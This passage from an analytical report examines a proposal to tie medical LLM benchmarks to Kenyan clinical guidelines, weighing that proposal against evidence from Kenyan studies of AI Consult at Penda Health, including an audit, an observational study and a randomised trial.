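But suppose the second criterion were "go to hospital at once if the child is too drowsy to drink". Nobody would run a trial that withheld this advice, so a formula based only on the certainty of evidence might give it 0.3 as well. Since HealthBench criteria are worth at most 10 points, the warning could never count for more than 3. Penalties would shrink in the same way, so a response that now loses 10 points for dangerous advice would lose 3 if the only evidence of harm were a few case reports.

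GRADE allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence in life-threatening situations, so weighting by the strength of the recommendation would be safer than weighting by the certainty of the evidence. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) proposes weighting by clinical importance instead, so that leaving out a safety-critical item lowers the score more than leaving out a minor detail.

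Evidence weights also pose a particular problem for Qhala. Researchers have run few trials on many neglected tropical diseases, so the evidence on them is often limited. The weights could therefore reduce the influence of diseases that, according to the critique, benchmarks should cover better.

### How good an anchor guidelines are

Guidelines go out of date, and outdated ones can make a model perform worse. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave seven Gemini models a superseded edition of the reference work, all seven did worse on the updated cases than with no guidance. The current edition raised their scores by 15 points on average. This supports putting dates on guidelines, but keeping them current takes a lot of work. Between December 2025 and September 2026, 140 of the American topics changed in clinically important ways. A national ministry will revise its guidelines less often than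 a commercial publisher revises a reference work, so the maintainers will have less to update, but patients will get older advice.

Guidelines also conflict. If Kenya's ministry and the WHO recommend different drugs, the override rule suggests following the ministry. That is sensible if the ministry chose its drug because of local resistance or supply, but much less so if it just hasn't updated the document. Deciding which is the case still requires expert judgement.

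BMJ Best Practice supplies expert opinion where evidence is scarce, as guideline committees generally do. Anchoring a rubric to guidelines therefore replaces one doctor's opinion with a committee's in many places. This is still an improvement, because a committee usually publishes its reasons and GRADE ratings show which parts are weakly supported, but it is a smaller improvement than the contrast between opinion and evidence suggests.

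Many patients also fall outside what a guideline covers. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart disease who was taking furosemide for swollen feet, a side effect of another drug, diltiazem. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites guidelines, recommended more furosemide. A rubric tied closely to guidelines might have scored that answer higher. They chose this single case to make the point, but clinics see plenty of patients who take several drugs at once.

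Doctors also score badly against this kind of standard. Nine primary care physicians in the Google study fully matched the reference work in only 50.5% of 200 cases, although only 2% of their plans were seriously wrong. They fell short mostly by leaving things out, and more than half of the cases concerned hospital or specialist care. A low score against guidelines can reflect either poor care or a sensible doctor's short note.

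The fourth part of Qhala's proposal is to use what happened to real patients, and Kaul and Khurshid would rely on this much more. They found only 16 reusable treatment benchmarks based on real outcomes among 4,609 published evaluations of LLMs in medicine. But outcomes are hard to use. Sicker patients get stronger treatment and still die more often, so a simple tally can make a good drug look harmful. A dispensary may also never learn what happened to a patient. For testing, Kaul and Khurshid prefer asking models to predict the results of past randomised trials. This avoids the bias from sicker patients getting stronger treatment, but only where someone has run a trial.

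### What has happened since

Adan and colleagues reviewed twelve African AI evaluation projects in November 2026. They class the HealthBench critique as "Proposal only" and record that the team ran no evaluation. They also class it as "dependent innovation", meaning Africans led the design but would need other people's computing resources to carry it out. They call this second label provisional because the critique itself did not require running a model.

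They are probably right about training a model, but less clearly right about scoring one. Qhala had used a commercial Google model to draft Alama Health QA, so it had some access. The team could have linked a few hundred HealthBench criteria to Kenyan guidelines, reweighted them and regraded the same answers. That would have shown whether the change affects which model scores highest.

OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, HealthBench Professional (2026), has 525 conversations with clinicians. Its scoring adjusts for reply length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). This addresses one source of bias in the grading, but physicians still write the criteria, an LLM grades the replies, and the points do not depend on the strength of the evidence. OpenAI also sells models that its own benchmark ranks, which *MDIA* (2026) raises as a potential conflict of interest.

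Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five LLMs look for flaws in the new criteria. A majority flagged 20.6% of the criteria as asking the grader to check a claim without enough information to do so, and 55.9% as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing. These figures are rough because the LLMs often disagreed about which criteria were faulty. The researchers then split criteria that bundled several requirements and regraded the same answers. Under one grader, scores fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points, but the ranking of the six models stayed the same. If evidence weights also shifted every model's score by a similar amount, they would matter little to a clinic choosing a product and more to a developer using the rubric for training.

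Other groups have since built parts of what Qhala proposed. *GAPS* (2025) uses a GRADE-based AI agent to write rubrics and sorts their contents into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have. Zhao and colleagues linked every criterion that states a medical claim to a passage in a dated source, though they weighted criteria by clinical importance. Each of the ten models they tested answered at least 311 of 319 questions about guidelines correctly, but the models scored only 18% to 45% on cases built from real laboratory reports. They were especially poor at stating the rule that applied and naming a source for it. Since the models can already recall guidelines, a reward based on guidelines would have to test whether models can apply them to patients.

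Japan offers the closest precedent for a Kenyan version. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, used a machine translation of all 5,000 HealthBench conversations and concluded that translation was not enough. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) rebuilt 79 of the conversations for the Japanese health system. An LLM drafted the changes and handled routine substitutions well, but restructuring the criteria and resetting their weights required specialist judgement. A group of physicians like the one that revised Alama could manage 79 conversations.

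## What studies in Kenyan clinics show about these claims

Researchers outside Qhala ran all the studies described here, and none of the studies used Alama Health QA. They are relevant to Qhala's case because they tested similar claims in Kenya, namely that LLMs can help health workers and that good written answers may not lead to benefits for patients. The evidence on patient benefit ranges from tests on written cases, which are the weakest, to a randomised trial with almost 10,000 patients. Newer models have replaced every model in these studies, so the exact error rates are probably out of date.

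### Kenyan doctors and LLMs on the same written cases

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* compared answers from 51 Kenyan doctors with answers from five LLMs: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and MedGemma, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. They answered 507 short cases, or vignettes, drawn from thousands that 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties had written based on their own work. Six Kenyan family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 in 11 areas without being told who wrote them. The table gives average scores in five of the areas, and higher is always better.

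| Area | Doctors | Range across the five LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Not omitting critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Limited harm if the advice is wrong | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Not including irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The doctors were probably better than these scores suggest. They had to answer as if advising a nurse, who would already know the basics, and they wrote by hand, with a median length of 100 words. The LLMs' median lengths ranged from 377 to 1,015 words, which may have raised their scores. The prompt also told each model to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines where appropriate. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. The physicians who scored the answers often disagreed, and they may have guessed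 which answers came from an LLM.

Even so, the results fit poorly with the strongest version of Qhala's argument. Mutisya and colleagues reported significant performance gaps for LLMs on local scenarios, but in this study even the lowest-scoring model averaged 4.25 for agreement with guidelines on cases written by Kenyan nurses. There may still be a gap, since the study used only English and had no American cases for comparison, but it doesn't seem to have been large enough to make the advice generally poor.

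The five models' scores were also too close for a clinic to choose between them with much confidence. Qhala's benchmark could have the same problem if most current models do well on it.

### The audit of AI Consult

The other main studies concern AI Consult, a clinical decision support tool at Penda Health. Penda is a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics are staffed mostly by clinical officers, who train for three years and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda added the tool to its electronic records in February 2024. In the first version, an officer clicked a button during the visit to get comments on the notes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

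In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) audited this version using visits from July to September 2024. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 records, comparing the officer's first notes, the model's advice and the final notes. They judged that 1,455 of the responses (99%) aligned with local guidelines, and found hallucinations, meaning invented or inaccurate information, in 50 (3.4%). In one, the model read "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. In another, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

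The physicians also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), and rated 37 of these as major safety concerns. Inappropriate medication was the most common problem, followed by failure to mention a critical alternative diagnosis. Only 14 responses failed on alignment, so at least 101 of the harmful ones passed. A response can follow the guideline for the condition it discusses and still miss a more serious condition, or include one unsuitable drug among several sensible suggestions.

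Alignment with guidelines is therefore not enough to show safety, so the guideline-based rubric Qhala proposes would need separate criteria for harm.

The 7.8% figure is uncertain because a single reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns, and a later check found that many were judgement calls. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice. The officers' own first notes raised a safety concern in 37% of records, so a tool that is sometimes wrong could still reduce the total risk if officers followed its good advice and rejected the bad.

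Officers left their notes unchanged in 917 visits (62%). Harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of 115 cases (58%), whereas officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to follow harmful guidance. But some of the harmful responses endorsed a mistake already in the notes, so an officer who ignored such a response would appear to have followed it. Beneficial advice usually counted only if the officer changed something. Some of the difference may therefore come from officers leaving their notes as they were.

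Penda had not given this version any Kenyan guidelines, so its 99% alignment is further evidence that a foreign model can know a good deal about Kenyan practice. The paper says that inappropriate advice was often poorly suited to Kenyan clinics, for instance because it required unavailable tests, but it counts only 3 of the 115 harmful responses as culturally or contextually inappropriate. Even a few bad suggestions may do wider damage, because clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool when its advice did not fit their setting, and officers who distrust a tool will ignore its good advice too. Local testing could therefore be worthwhile even if it catches few dangerous errors.

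### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda rebuilt AI Consult in January 2025. The new version, which also used GPT-4o, ran in the background and displayed a green, yellow or red signal as the officer typed. Officers had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they could overrule it. The prompt now included a summary of Kenyan guidelines.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half of the officers access to AI Consult. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped analyse it. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

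These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that unusually high starting error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit. The raters also agreed poorly about which visits contained an error, but this is less worrying because random disagreement between blinded raters tends to hide a real difference rather than create one.

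A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompted officers to write more, and by the end of the study their median note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. If an officer without the tool asked about a cough but didn't write it down, the raters could have counted an error that never happened. This seems most likely in history-taking, which also had the largest effect, at 32%. Some of the improvement was probably in care and some in record-keeping, but we can't tell from the ratings how much was in each.

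The way Penda introduced the tool mattered a great deal. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could easily have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached officers and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The 13% reduction came after these changes. The underlying model was the same in both periods, so its benchmark score would have been too.

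Officers still wanted more local content. One reported problems with the advice on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies, and asked for Kenyan guidelines. This feedback is probably the study's best support for Qhala's approach, because a question set like Alama could reveal such gaps before a tool reaches patients.

Penda also called patients eight days after their visits, but about 60% did not answer. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

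In the patient data, those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think this reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. Qhala plans to feed outcomes back into scoring, and a scoring rule that treated not going elsewhere as a success could reward prescribing unnecessary antibiotics.

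### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran the strongest test, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult 2.0, which used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit.

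The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing which group the patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

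After adjustment for clinic and officer, the result reversed, with the odds of failure 23% lower in the AI group, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The Kawangware clinic, for example, had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted result shows a clear effect. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

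Press reports could leave different impressions. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but not the raw counts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* gave the raw counts without the adjustment.

The tool did improve what officers wrote. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis, a comprehensive note and an appropriate treatment plan were each roughly 70% higher when officers had AI Consult. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so this result too may partly reflect the model's writing. Antibiotic use for fever and treatment of high blood pressure showed no clear change. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run.

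In the trial, plans improved but patients had no measured gain, which supports Qhala's call for feedback from outcomes. A developer who looked only at the notes would have called the tool a clear success. But the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, for three reasons.

**Treatment rarely failed.** The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If the tool prevented one failure in five, the expected counts would be about 94 failures without it and 75 with it. Two groups given identical care would differ by that much by chance about one time in six, and more often after accounting for the grouping of patients by officer. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

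A 14-day follow-up can miss the harm from poor care. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the clinical officer does. Untreated high blood pressure may do no visible harm for years. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and a trial like this one would have recorded no failure.

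All the patients came from one network, Penda, which is private and urban and already audits its officers' work. Before it used any LLM, a simpler system of reminders and other quality work had raised its adherence to guidelines from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%. A rural dispensary might gain more from AI Consult because it has more errors to prevent, or less if it lacks the recommended drugs, laboratory tests or a working internet connection. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-stage evaluation of a different tool in two public facilities, but both are larger than a dispensary.

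The same limits apply to safety. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a statement from the University of Birmingham, one of the institutions involved, calls the tool safe. Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, which is reassuring. But Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and does not show that care with the tool is as safe as care without it.

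Mateen's estimate also shows that outcome feedback would be hard to collect. A clinic that sees 30 patients a day, 300 days a year, would need more than 15 years to see 139,000. Qhala's scheme would have to pool records from many clinics, and even then the developer might replace the model before the results arrived. The trial's results came out almost a year after it enrolled its last patient in July 2025. A benchmark takes hours, so it remains a sensible first check on each new version, even though it can't show that patients do better.

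### Okumu's three questions

Nicholas Okumu, an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital, took no part in the trial. In March 2026, before its results appeared, Okumu (2026), in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, contrasted two earlier studies of AI Consult and warned against celebrating too soon. Two months later he argued in a Kenyan newspaper that the main failures of health AI in Africa lie outside the technology. Okumu (2026), in *The 3-question test African health AI fails quite often*, would ask of any tool:

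1. **Who designed it?** An African clinician, patient advocate or frontline health worker should have been in the room when the developers defined the problem.
2. **Who owns the data?** If data leave the continent, African institutions should have equal rights to the resulting model.
3. **Who is accountable when it fails?** If the only answer is the local clinician who used it, Okumu writes, "the governance is a fiction".

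Okumu says that around 80% of African health AI pilots never get past that stage, and he blames a lack of clinicians, data clauses, accountability and training budgets. Gitau blamed a market that does not understand AI. Okumu attributes the 80% to "most credible estimates" without naming one, so his explanation is no better supported than hers, although Penda's experience with coaching suggests that training matters.

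Okumu's main example fits Qhala's argument better than he acknowledges. For months he had a foreign AI scribe, software that turns a consultation into notes. When a mother switched between Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi slang, it produced a transcript that was almost entirely wrong but showed no sign of uncertainty. Okumu calls this a design failure, which it may have been, but a short test on recordings of Kenyan patients would have exposed the problem before he installed the software. He also praises AfriMed-QA, so he doesn't oppose testing.

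AI Consult does well on the first of the three questions because Penda's clinicians helped design it. It does less well on the second. The clinics protected privacy by removing patients' identifiers before sending notes to OpenAI's model, but this did not give a Kenyan institution rights to the model. It does worst on the third, because officers kept full responsibility for their decisions during the trial and Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the product fell outside its remit.

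Even a perfect score on Alama would not change a tool's answers to Okumu's questions, which would not have caught the harmful advice in the audit. Qhala's policy work addresses some of the same issues, since Abiero's brief has sections in which Abiero asks for independent oversight and warns about the extraction of African data. The two approaches differ mostly in priority. Okumu would put his questions into public tenders and into Kenya's AI bill, then in draft, so that a buyer could reject a tool before anyone measured its accuracy. That seems right for data rights and liability, which are hard to renegotiate once a clinic depends on a product. It is less clearly right for design, because a foreign tool that does well in Kenyan clinics could still help patients there.
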